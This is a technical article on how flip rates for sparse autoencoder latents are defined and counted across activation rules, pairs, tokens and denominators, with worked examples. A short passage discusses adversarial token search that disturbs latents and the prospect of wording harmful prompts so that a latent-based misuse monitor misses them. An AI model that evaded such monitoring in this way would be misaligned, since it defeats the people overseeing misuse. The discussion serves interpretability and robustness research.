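# Defining and normalizing flip rates for sparse autoencoder latents

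## What a latent flip is and what flip rates are used for

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger model, usually a language model, as a short list of active components. Researchers call these components latents (many papers say "features") and hope that each one stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a harmful request. A latent flips when it turns on or off after somebody changes the input or the model's internal state. A flip rate is the share of latents that flip. Researchers cite flip rates as evidence for or against the reliability of sparse autoencoders, but the same few flips can produce a small or large rate depending on how they are counted.

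### From text to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. Between blocks, it carries a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, which many of these experiments still use. We write $x$ for the vector at one layer and one position, which is the model's activation at that point.

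The entries of $x$ are hard to interpret individually because a single entry tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than $x$ has entries, so concepts have to share entries. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder has many latents, often tens of thousands, which is far more than the number of entries in $x$. Researchers train it to reconstruct $x$ accurately while using only a few latents at a time. The full set of latents is often called a dictionary.

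The encoder first computes a score for every latent and then applies an activation rule $\sigma$ to the scores:

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p)$$

The decoder turns the result back into an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The row determines the latent's pre-activation $p_i$. The activation function $\sigma$ maps most pre-activations to zero, and the common choices (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) differ in which ones they zero. The result, $z_i$, is the latent's activation. The column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstructed vector, scaled by $z_i$.

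*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) writes the encoder in this form, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) leaves out the subtraction of $b_{\text{dec}}$. The two forms are equivalent because subtracting a fixed vector only shifts the encoder's bias. But running a dictionary under the wrong convention shifts every pre-activation by a constant, so some latents will turn on or off for reasons unrelated to the model.

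The rebuilt vector is only approximately right. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that two public dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, left 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. So a latent is part of a learned description of the model, and a flip is primarily a change in that description. A flip count alone can't establish whether the model itself changed by a comparable amount.

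The latents with $z_i > 0$ at a position make up the active set. Bolik and colleagues call this set the "signature", and when a word spans several tokens they include every latent that is active at any of them. L0 is the size of the active set, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the term in the usual way, for the mean number of active latents per token. L0 is always small compared with the size of the dictionary. The Pythia-70M dictionaries have at most 16 of 32,768 latents active, and the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries tested in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) have about 50 of 32,768. Well over 99% of latents are inactive at any given position, and this imbalance causes many of the problems with flip rates.

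### Flips and the changes that cause them

Counting flips takes a pair: an original input or activation and a changed version of it, with the active set recorded for both. Write $z$ for the latents before the change and $z'$ for the latents after it. Latent $i$ has flipped when exactly one of the two values is above zero. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as an indicator that is one for a flip and zero otherwise:

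$$\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0] \neq \mathbb{1}[z'_i > 0]\,\big]$$

An off-flip is a latent's change from on to off, and an on-flip is the reverse. The definition ignores the size of the change, so a latent that falls from 40 to 2 has not flipped, while one that falls from 0.01 to zero has.

*PSF-Med* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images, gives an example of an on-flip. One latent was "essentially inactive" for a question about fluid around the lungs, then rose by 268 units for a paraphrase of the same question. The example comes from a set of 158 cases chosen because the model's yes-or-no answer also changed, so it can't be used to estimate how common such jumps are. Whether it counts as a flip can also depend on the definition, because an "essentially inactive" latent is not necessarily at zero.

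The mildest way to produce a pair is to reword a text while keeping its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They say that a latent "drops out" if it is on for the source text and off for the paraphrase. Bolik and colleagues add a compatible adjective to a noun, so that "a shovel" becomes "a yellow shovel", and check which of the noun's latents stay on. Mei and Ma change the text around a request but not the request itself, for example by putting an unrelated sentence before it.

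Li and colleagues tested single-word replacements both as ordinary edits and as attacks. For the ordinary edits, they asked a language model to swap one word for a synonym, 50 times per input. For the attacks, they searched for the one token that would disturb the latents most, using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had built to break the safety training of chatbots. It uses gradients to shortlist promising tokens, tries them out, and keeps the best. The flip rate from synonyms measures the effect of everyday variation in wording, while the rate from the search measures what an attacker with access to the model can achieve. Quoting the search rate as an everyday rate would be misleading.

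An experimenter can also bypass the text by adding random noise directly to $x$ and encoding it again, so that the size of the disturbance is known exactly. Papers add noise in different places, though, so it's worth checking where each one does. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares latents on original and noisy images, so the noise passes through the whole model first. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds noise inside the autoencoder, which leaves the model's activation unchanged. At the highest noise levels, this scrambles TopK's selection until the overlap is close to chance.

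Researchers can also intervene on a latent at one layer and observe the dictionary at the next. Li set single latents to zero and found that the next layer's active set changed in 74 to 89% of cases across five public pairs of dictionaries. A case counts as changed if even one latent enters or leaves the active set, so most of the set may still be the same. The absence of a flip is also ambiguous because, as *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) points out, a second latent may be driving the same downstream latent, and removing only one of them then has no visible effect.

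Finally, the model can change while the text and the dictionary stay fixed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) changes the model by quantizing it, which means storing its weights at lower precision.

### Why flips matter

Researchers usually label a latent by reading texts that activate it. If the texts are all harmful requests, they call it the "harmful request" latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that this procedure gives no information about harmful requests that leave the latent off. Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each latent, then checked whether the latent activated again. Of 1,347 latents that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

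About 6% of the well-labelled latents therefore had serious gaps, so most held up. But this excludes almost four-fifths of the sampled latents, which had already been discarded because they were too rare or failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The remaining failures look genuine, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. The test texts were new rather than edited copies of an original, so this measures something slightly different from a flip rate, though the underlying concern is the same.

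Flips matter more when someone relies on the latent's label. Suppose a company monitors the "harmful request" latent to catch misuse. An off-flip under rewording is then a missed request, and an on-flip is a false alarm. Li and colleagues worry that users could deliberately word a harmful prompt so that it produces harmless-looking latents. Huang and colleagues argue that if an explanation, an audit or an intervention depends on a latent, the latent should persist as long as the meaning does.

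However, a high flip rate across the active set doesn't show that a particular monitor will fail. When Li and colleagues swapped in synonyms, the overlap between the most active latents before and after fell by roughly 30%, yet none of the latents they were tracking changed state. They had picked the latents with the highest or lowest activations on each input, which are presumably the hardest to change. A monitor built on a strongly active latent might still work even when much of the active set changes.

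Flips also matter for circuits, which map which latents at one layer drive which latents at later layers. The standard way to draw a circuit estimates the effect of a change while keeping the original active set fixed, so it leaves out the effect of flips. In Li's experiments, when an intervention did alter the active set, the latents that entered or left it accounted on average for 73 to 84% of the change in the next layer's latents, measured by squared size.

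Some flips are correct. One of Mei and Ma's edits replaces the name Maya with Olivia. If the dictionary has a latent for the name Maya, that latent should turn off. Paraphrases raise a milder form of the same problem, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may encode exactly the wording that a paraphrase changes. A flip is evidence against a latent's label only if the text still contains what the label names.

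### One event, three numbers

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, and 67 of them are on for some sentence. When somebody rewords the sentence, 16 of those 67 turn off and 16 others turn on.

Of all the latents in the dictionary, 32 (0.2%) changed state. Of the latents that were initially on, 16 turned off, an off-flip rate of 24%. Of the latents on in at least one version, 39% were on in only one, which is the Jaccard distance.

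All three numbers are correct. The first makes the dictionary look very stable, but even if all 67 active latents had turned off and 67 different ones had turned on, only 0.8% of the dictionary would have flipped. An author could accurately report the first number to reassure readers or the third to alarm them.

Real dictionaries behave much the same way. Mei and Ma ran 1,000 prompts through 27 public dictionaries for eight language models, made six kinds of change to each prompt, and compared the latents at the same target word before and after each change. The Jaccard distances below are one minus the overlap Mei and Ma report.

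| Change to the prompt | Off-flip rate | Share of the new active set that was off before | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 46.9% | 46.2% | 61.7% |
| Distracting task in front | 48.7% | 49.0% | 63.9% |
| Instruction to restate or present the answer differently | 45.1% | 45.3% | 60.6% |
| Request placed inside a format label | 47.8% | 49.6% | 61.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 18.7% | 19.8% | 30.8% |
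| Minor word replaced | 13.3% | 13.3% | 22.4% |

Adding punctuation, such as a stray comma, turns off almost a fifth of the active set, more than replacing a word does. The table can't show whether this is a flaw in the dictionaries or whether the comma shifts the model's own activation a good deal, in which case the latents would reflect a real change.

A flip rate alone therefore leaves out three details. The first is what value counts as on. Mei and Ma accept any nonzero value, while the study of noisy images includes an analysis that requires at least 0.1, and a stricter cutoff can change which latents flip. The second is the denominator, which could be the 16,384 latents in the dictionary, the 67 that were on before, or the 83 that were on at either time. The third is the baseline for comparison, which could be chance, the model's ordinary neurons, or how much the activation itself moved.

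## When a latent counts as on under ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

Each activation rule sets its own boundary that the pre-activation $p_i$ must exceed for a latent to be on, so the same change in $p_i$ can flip the latent under one rule but not another. The margin $\mu_i$ is $p_i$ minus that boundary. A latent is on exactly when its margin is positive, and it flips when its margin changes sign.

| Rule | A latent keeps its score if | Boundary | Margin | Smallest nonzero activation |
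|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $p_i > 0$ | Zero | $p_i$ | Arbitrarily close to zero |
| JumpReLU | $p_i > \theta_i$ | $\theta_i$, learned for each latent | $p_i - \theta_i$ | Just above $\theta_i$ |
| TopK | $p_i$ is positive and among the $k$ largest at its position | The $k$th largest score among the other latents, or zero if that is larger | $p_i$ minus this boundary | Just above this boundary |
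| BatchTopK, training | $p_i$ is positive and among the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ positions | The $nk$th largest of the other scores in the batch, or zero if that is larger | $p_i$ minus this boundary | Just above this boundary |
| BatchTopK, inference | $p_i > \theta$ | $\theta$, one value for all latents | $p_i - \theta$ | Just above $\theta$ |

The examples below apply each rule to the same six latents, A to F, with pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.55, 0.45, 0.02 and −0.3. Real dictionaries trained under different rules learn different encoder weights, so their pre-activations would differ, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of the rule.

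### ReLU and JumpReLU

ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so $z_i = \max(p_i, 0)$. Latents A to E are on, and F is off. The activation rises continuously from zero, so E counts as on at 0.02 just as A does at 3.0.

Some of these small activations are probably mistakes. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU leaves such a latent slightly on in texts that have nothing to do with the concept. Lowering the encoder's bias would turn it off there, but would also shrink its activation wherever the concept is present. JumpReLU avoids this trade-off by giving each latent its own positive threshold $\theta_i$:

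$$z_i = p_i\,H(p_i - \theta_i)$$

$H$ is a step function that equals one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The activation is zero below the threshold and equals the whole pre-activation above it, so the activation jumps from zero to about $\theta_i$ at the threshold. If all six latents have a threshold of 0.5, A, B and C are on. C has a margin of 0.05, and D has one of −0.05.

Thresholds differ between latents in a trained dictionary, so an activation of 0.3 may be impossible for one latent and well above the threshold for another. To compute margins, an analyst has to read the thresholds from the dictionary's saved parameters. The sample code from Rajamanoharan and colleagues stores the logarithm of each threshold to keep the threshold positive during training, so the saved number needs exponentiating. The code also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations before comparing them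 with the thresholds. This doesn't affect which latents are on, but an analyst who records the scores after the ReLU will get zero instead of −0.3 for F, and a margin of −0.5 instead of −0.8. Whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as on is a matter of convention, and the code treats it as off.

Gated sparse autoencoders, an earlier design, fit the same scheme once the analyst has derived the threshold. They compute one score that determines whether a latent is on and another that determines how strongly. In the usual version, the encoder weights for the strength score are those for the on-off score multiplied by a positive factor $e^{r_i}$ for each latent. The latent is then on when the strength score exceeds both zero and $b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i} b_{\text{gate},i}$, where $b_{\text{mag},i}$ is the bias of the strength score and $b_{\text{gate},i}$ is the bias of the on-off score.

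### TopK

TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores at each position and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder as

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

where $b_{\text{pre}}$ plays the role of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the earlier formula. With $k = 3$, latents A, B and C are on. They are also the ones that are on under JumpReLU, but the boundary is now another latent's score. D turns on if it rises above C's score of 0.55, and C turns off if it falls below D's score of 0.45.

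Write $p_{(k)}$ for the $k$th largest score at a position. Assuming that no two scores are equal and none is exactly zero, Li gives the margin as

$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} p_i - \max\big(p_{(k+1)},\,0\big) & \text{if latent } i \text{ is selected} \\[4pt] p_i - \max\big(p_{(k)},\,0\big) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

A selected latent stays on until its score drops to that of the highest-scoring unselected latent, so the first line uses the $(k+1)$th score. The margins of A to F are 2.55, 0.75, 0.10, −0.10, −0.53 and −0.85. Subtracting the $k$th score from every latent's score instead would give C a margin of zero wherever it ranked third, however far behind the fourth latent was.

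Huang and colleagues also use "top-$k$ margin" for a different quantity, the gap $p_{(k)} - p_{(k+1)}$, which describes the whole position rather than one latent. In the example this gap is 0.10, the same as C's margin. The gap and a latent's margin differ when the scores on either side of the cutoff are both negative, because both of those latents are then off.

Under TopK, the smallest nonzero activation, or cutoff, varies from one position to the next. At the positions Li measured in five public pairs of dictionaries, the cutoff was between 6% and 15% of the largest score. So a latent with the same pre-activation at two positions could be on at the one with weak scores and off at the one with strong scores.

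#### Selected latents that are not on

The margin formula needs the zeros because a latent can be among the $k$ largest and still have a negative score. With $k = 6$, TopK selects all six latents, including F at −0.3. Most implementations then apply a ReLU, which sets F to zero, so F does not count as on even though TopK selected it.

Descriptions of TopK differ on whether and when to apply a ReLU. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the design with a linear activation, so a selected negative score would stay negative. Gao and colleagues leave the ReLU out of their formula but include it in their code. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, applies the ReLU before the selection. The same latents are on whether the ReLU comes before or after the selection, because every positive score outranks every zero or negative one either way. Leaving the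 ReLU out changes the result if an analyst counts every nonzero activation as on, because F would then count.

Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, while Huang and colleagues report that the $k$th score is often negative as $k$ grows. Both groups trained dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues used fairly small dictionaries, with at most 12,288 latents, and values of $k$ up to 128. A small dictionary has fewer latents that could plausibly score above zero on a given token. Counting the positive activations at each position shows whether a particular dictionary has $k$ positive scores there.

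Counting top-$k$ membership instead of positive activations misses some flips. Suppose $k = 5$ and the scores of latents A to F change to 2.8, 1.3, 0.48, 0.52, −0.01 and −0.2. A to E are selected before and after, so top-$k$ membership doesn't change. But E's score has fallen from 0.02 to −0.01, which the ReLU sets to zero, so E has turned off. Dropping the zeros from the margin formula causes a similar error. E's margin before the change is 0.02, but subtracting F's score of −0.3 would give 0.32, which overstates how far E is from turning off.

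#### Two causes of an off-flip

A TopK latent can turn off because other latents outrank it, or because its own score falls to zero or below while it stays in the top $k$. Huang and colleagues report the two causes separately. In the $k = 5$ example, E turned off because its score fell. In the $k = 3$ example, if F rises from −0.3 to 1.0 and the other scores stay the same, F moves into third place and C turns off even though its score is still 0.55.

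The distinction affects how to interpret an off-flip. If C is a latent for legal language, its unchanged score suggests that the encoder detects as much legal language as before and that something else has become more prominent. C could turn off while its own score rises, if F's score overtakes it. When a score falls to zero, however, the encoder's evidence for that latent has changed. On-flips are ambiguous in the same way, since a competitor's falling score can turn a latent on.

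Some off-flips have both causes. With $k = 5$, suppose E falls to −0.01 while F rises to 0.1. E is now outside the top five, so it counts as outranked in Huang and colleagues' scheme, but it would have turned off even without competition. An analyst measuring how many flips are due to competition should count these cases separately.

The selection itself can also introduce flips. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their TopK dictionaries with a fast algorithm that finds the $k$ largest scores only approximately, and found that it performed about as well as an exact one. Similar average performance doesn't guarantee the same active set at a given position, so exact selection is safer for counting flips. Rounding can introduce flips too, because bfloat16, a number format many people use to save memory, represents values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.004. Two scores closer together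 than that can round to the same value, and which latent stays on then depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Three changes to the same six latents

The table applies three changes to the original scores, with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 and $k = 3$.

| Change | New scores, A to F | ReLU flips | JumpReLU flips | TopK flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every score by 0.9 | 2.7, 1.08, 0.495, 0.405, 0.018, −0.27 | 0 | 1 (C off) | 0 |
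| Raise only F to 1.0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.55, 0.45, 0.02, 1.0 | 1 (F on) | 1 (F on) | 2 (F on, C off) |
| Change all six scores | 2.8, 1.3, 0.48, 0.52, −0.01, −0.2 | 1 (E off) | 2 (C off, D on) | 2 (C off, D on) |

When all six scores change, ReLU and JumpReLU flip different latents. E flips under ReLU because it crosses zero. C and D flip under JumpReLU because they cross 0.5, and under TopK because they swap places in the ranking. So if someone reports that ReLU dictionaries are more stable than TopK ones, part of the difference may come from where the rules put their boundaries.

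The same change also shows a limit of the TopK margin. C fell by 0.07 and D rose by 0.07, both less than their margins of 0.10, yet both flipped. A margin measures how far a latent's score has to move to flip the latent while every other score stays fixed. Under ReLU and JumpReLU the other scores are irrelevant, so a latent flips exactly when its own score crosses the boundary. Under TopK, one latent's score can fall while another's rises, so the two can swap places even if neither score moves by its full margin. Li proves that, on an idealised linear model block, a latent whose score falls by less than its margin can turn off only if its fall and some unselected latent's rise add up to at least the margin. Here they add up to 0.14.

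Li also gives a condition under which no TopK latent can flip. The $k$th score must be positive, and every score must move by less than both the $k$th score and half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th scores. In the example, the smaller of these is 0.05. The condition is strict, because a large change in one top-ranked score violates it even if that change doesn't put any latent near the cutoff at risk of flipping. Huang and colleagues found that individual margins still help predict which latents turn off under paraphrase.

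If $k$ latents are on both before and after a change, TopK produces equal numbers of on-flips and off-flips, because each latent that turns off makes room for exactly one other. Adding the two together then doubles the count without adding information. More generally, for any rule,

$$\text{on-flips} - \text{off-flips} = \text{size of active set after} - \text{size of active set before}$$

Under ReLU and JumpReLU, the number of active latents can change, so an analyst should report both how many latents turn on and how many turn off. If these two numbers differ for a TopK dictionary, either some of the top $k$ scores weren't positive or the software applied a different rule.

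### BatchTopK in training and at inference

TopK uses the same number of latents at every position, even if the position carries very little information. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the $nk$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ positions during training, which gives an average of $k$ per position. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) plots the number of latents that are on at each position for one dictionary, and the counts range from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts come from the token that marks the beginning of a text.

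A latent's state now depends on the other positions in the batch. Suppose the batch contains this position and one other, and $k = 3$, so the rule keeps six of the twelve scores. If the other position has scores of 5.0, 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1, only A and B are on at this position. If it has scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4, A, B, C and D are on. C and D flip between the two batches even though the scores at their own position are the same.

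Researchers therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest positive activation in each of many batches and average them:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

$z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ at position $i$ of batch $X$. In the two small batches above, the smallest positive activations are 1.2 and 0.3, so $\theta$ is their average, 0.75, and only A and B are on at inference. *VFUSE* (2026), which applies BatchTopK to proteins, also switches to a fixed threshold at inference so that activations don't depend on the batch.

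The fixed-threshold version matches the batch rule on average at best, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the two "equivalent". In the second small batch, C and D are on under the batch rule and off under the fixed threshold. The difference is probably small with realistic batches. Bussmann and colleagues used a batch size of 4,096, and the cutoff should vary much less across batches of that size than across batches of two. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when someone evaluates a few texts with the dictionary still in training mode. Putting a text and its paraphrase in the same batch increases that risk, because their latents then compete for places.

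With the fixed threshold, BatchTopK behaves like JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. Raising F to 1.0 would cause one flip instead of two, because F can turn on without turning another latent off. The same goes for an ordinary TopK dictionary if a threshold replaces its rule, and a flip rate measured after that change describes the threshold rule. Gao and colleagues tried this replacement and found that it reconstructed the model's activations as well as TopK only when it left fewer latents on than the dictionary had used in training.

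### Flips caused by scale alone

Multiplying every score by 0.9 preserves the signs and the ranking, so nothing flips under ReLU or TopK. JumpReLU and BatchTopK at inference compare scores with a fixed positive threshold, so latents with scores just above it turn off. Under these two rules, shrinking all scores by the same factor can produce only off-flips, and increasing them by the same factor can produce only on-flips.

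The effect can be large for latents that are rarely on. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained models on their own output for five generations and tested whether dictionaries from before this training still worked. In an appendix they calculate how often one coordinate of the model's activation would exceed a fixed threshold $\tau$ if it had a normal distribution with mean zero and its variance started at $\lambda$ and grew by $\sigma^2$ each generation. After $t$ generations, the probability that its absolute value exceeds $\tau$ is

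$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau}{\sqrt{\lambda + t\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold starts at two standard deviations, the coordinate exceeds it 4.6% of the time. When the standard deviation grows by 10%, this rises to 6.9%. With a threshold at three standard deviations, the same growth takes the figure from 0.27% to 0.64%, more than double. Real latents are on only for positive scores, which halves all four numbers but leaves the ratios alone.

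Gupte and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and it doesn't explain all their results. In the simplified model, equal growth of variance in every direction leaves the best linear dictionary unchanged, so further training shouldn't reduce the excess in L0. In their experiments, continuing to train the dictionary on the new activations did reduce it, so something besides scale must have changed in the real models.

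Scaling the model's activation $x$ also isn't quite the same as scaling the scores, because the encoder has biases. If $p(x)$ is the vector of pre-activations for $x$, then multiplying $x$ by a factor $c$ gives

$$p(cx) = c\,p(x) + (1 - c)\,p(0), \qquad p(0) = b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

Suppose latent E has a score of −0.5 when the activation is zero. Multiplying $x$ by 0.9 changes E's score from 0.02 to $0.018 - 0.05 = -0.032$, so E turns off under ReLU. The −0.05 is a tenth of E's score at zero activation. This term differs from latent to latent, so it can also change the TopK ranking. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor therefore doesn't change which latents are on under ReLU or TopK, but multiplying $x$ by such a factor can.

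Preprocessing can determine whether the scale of $x$ affects which latents are on. Gao and colleagues rescale each activation vector to length one before encoding it, so multiplying $x$ by a positive constant has no effect on their latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescale activations so that their squared length averages one, which preserves differences in scale between positions. If an analyst skips this rescaling and the raw activations are longer than the rescaled ones, the learned thresholds will be too low for most scores and too many latents will be on.

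To find out how many flips come from scale, an analyst can rescale the changed activation to the length of the original, encode it again and count the flips that disappear. These flips deserve separate treatment because most language models normalise the residual stream before passing it to each block. If only the length of $x$ changes, the next block receives practically the same input, even though several latents in a JumpReLU dictionary may flip.

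### Cutoffs chosen by the analyst

When researchers set their own cutoff, like the 0.1 in the study of noisy images, the effective boundary is the higher of that cutoff and the rule's own boundary. A cutoff of 0.1 makes no difference to a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5, but it can make many weakly active latents in a ReLU dictionary count as off.

Analysts may add a cutoff to stop tiny activations from producing flips, but the cutoff can raise the flip count. With a cutoff of 0.5, changing all six scores causes two flips under ReLU instead of one. E's move from 0.02 to −0.01 no longer counts, but C and D cross the cutoff. A cutoff also makes the flip count under TopK sensitive to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 0.9 takes C from 0.55 to 0.495, which counts as an off-flip even though TopK still selects C and the decoder still uses it.

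Papers that use a cutoff need to state its value and units. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that shrinking a latent's encoder weights and enlarging its decoder column to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. For example, halving a ReLU latent's encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder column would take its activation from 0.15 to 0.075, below a cutoff of 0.1, without changing its contribution to the reconstruction. Li avoids this ambiguity by giving every decoder column length one and measuring activations in the units of the residual stream. A cutoff of 0.1 then means the same thing for every latent in a dictionary, though it can still be stricter for a model with small activations than for one with large activations.

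## Turning flips into a rate: pairs, tokens and denominators

The activation rule and any cutoff determine what counts as a flip. To get a rate, an analyst must also choose which texts to compare, which of their tokens to check, and what to divide the number of flips by.

### What a pair holds constant

In a fair pair, both texts contain whatever the latent responds to. Researchers rarely know exactly what that is, so they hold something broader constant. In their adjective test, Bolik and colleagues keep the noun and its frame, "This is a ...", and add up to five adjectives from a hand-picked list. A paraphrase preserves only the overall meaning.

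Tian and colleagues tried to hold constant the property that activates each latent, without having to describe it. Most earlier tests looked for texts that matched a written description of the latent, so when the latent stayed off, either the latent or the description could be at fault. Tian and colleagues instead searched 2 million tokens of text for places where each latent was on and cut out snippets with ten tokens on either side. For each latent, they gave 15 snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for ten new texts with the traits the snippets shared. Ten of the snippets came from the latent's strongest activations, and the other five were a random sample weighted by activation strength. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it, so a sensitivity of 0.8 resembles an off-flip rate of 20%.

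The main test used a dictionary with about a million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Of the 1,347 well-labelled latents, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Some of these probably scored low by chance, because each was tested on only ten texts. A latent that responds to 70% of such texts in the long run has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less on ten of them. Chance is a poor explanation for the 23 latents that scored 0.2 or less, since a latent with that 70% response rate would score so low only about 0.2% of the time.

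The test depends on the new texts sharing the property, so Tian and colleagues had people check. The raters saw several of a latent's real examples next to one more text, without knowing where that text came from. It was either a generated text that had failed to activate the latent (62 cases), another real example (24) or a text generated for a different latent (16). The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples shown, compared with 83% of the additional real ones. They judged only one failed text unrelated, and they rated all 16 texts for other latents as weakly related or unrelated.

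That is good evidence that most failures come from the latents rather than the texts. But the samples are so small that the four-point gap is compatible with no gap or with one of about 20 points. One of the paper's authors also helped with the rating. Copying doesn't seem to have made the test too easy, since a generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

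The test did not hold the amount of preceding context constant. In about 30% of the generated texts, the word that was supposed to activate the latent had five or fewer tokens before it, and failures were more common in these texts. Eight highly interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the cause may be that the generated texts began with the key word. Raters would not notice this problem, because a text can look just like the examples even when it gives the model less context before the key word.

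Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. Smaller dictionaries of seven designs, trained on two models, showed the same trend. At a given width, sensitivity rose with L0.

These averages exclude every latent that stayed off in more than 10% of its own examples after Tian and colleagues cut those examples down to snippets. This filter removed 51% of the latents they evaluated at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. It avoids penalizing a latent for context missing from the snippet, but it also excludes latents that need more than a few words of context. Because the filter removes more latents from wide dictionaries, the remaining latents there are more strongly selected, and the true decline with width may be steeper than the reported one. Other cutoffs for the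 filter gave the same downward trend.

### Which tokens to compare

Suppose somebody adds the word "carefully" to a sentence, and a latent for legal language has these activations before and after:

| | The | lawyer | carefully | read | the | contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.0 | absent | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Changed | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent has turned off at the word "contract" but is still on at "lawyer", so it has not turned off across the whole sentence. Both the word-level and sentence-level descriptions are correct, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

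Comparing tokens by position gives the wrong result in this example. The fifth token is "contract" in the original and "the" in the changed version, so the latent would appear to turn off even if its activation at "contract" had stayed at 3.0. Any insertion or deletion shifts every later token, and so does a synonym that splits into a different number of tokens. Matching words instead of positions, and leaving out words that exist in only one version, avoids this error.

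Even with the words matched, the location of the edit affects the rate. The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The lawyer" comes before the insertion, so the latent can't flip there, apart from rounding errors. Across all five shared words, the latent is on at two and turns off at one of those, an off-flip rate of 50%. Across only the shared words after the insertion, the rate is 100%. Including the unaffected tokens makes a dictionary look more stable when the edits come late in the text.

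Reading only the last token avoids the matching problem if both versions end with the same word. Li and colleagues ensure this by adding "The previous sentence is about" to the end of every text and reading the latents at "about". The model has to gather the subject of the sentence there, so it is a sensible place to look for latents that represent the overall topic. However, the test may miss a latent that is on only at legal terms.

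Taking the union over tokens, which counts a latent as on if it is on anywhere in the text, also avoids the need to match words. But it hides a flip whenever the latent stays on at some other token, as it does at "lawyer". Longer texts also give a latent more chances to be on. If a latent has a 1% chance of being on at each token, independently of the others, it is on somewhere in 9.6% of ten-token texts and 18.2% of twenty-token texts. A paraphrase longer than its original will tend to produce on-flips even if nothing else has changed. Bolik and colleagues limit this problem by taking the union only over the tokens of a single noun, which is the same in both versions.

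Using a latent's maximum or mean activation over the tokens gives the same flips as the union, because activations are never negative and so both are above zero whenever any activation is. The methods can give different flips once the analyst adds a cutoff. In the example, the maximum falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and the mean from 1.0 to 0.33, so with a cutoff of 0.5 only the mean produces a flip.

Averaging the model's activation vectors first and then encoding the average is a different operation. The encoder is linear apart from its biases, so for a text of $T$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

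$$p\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t)$$

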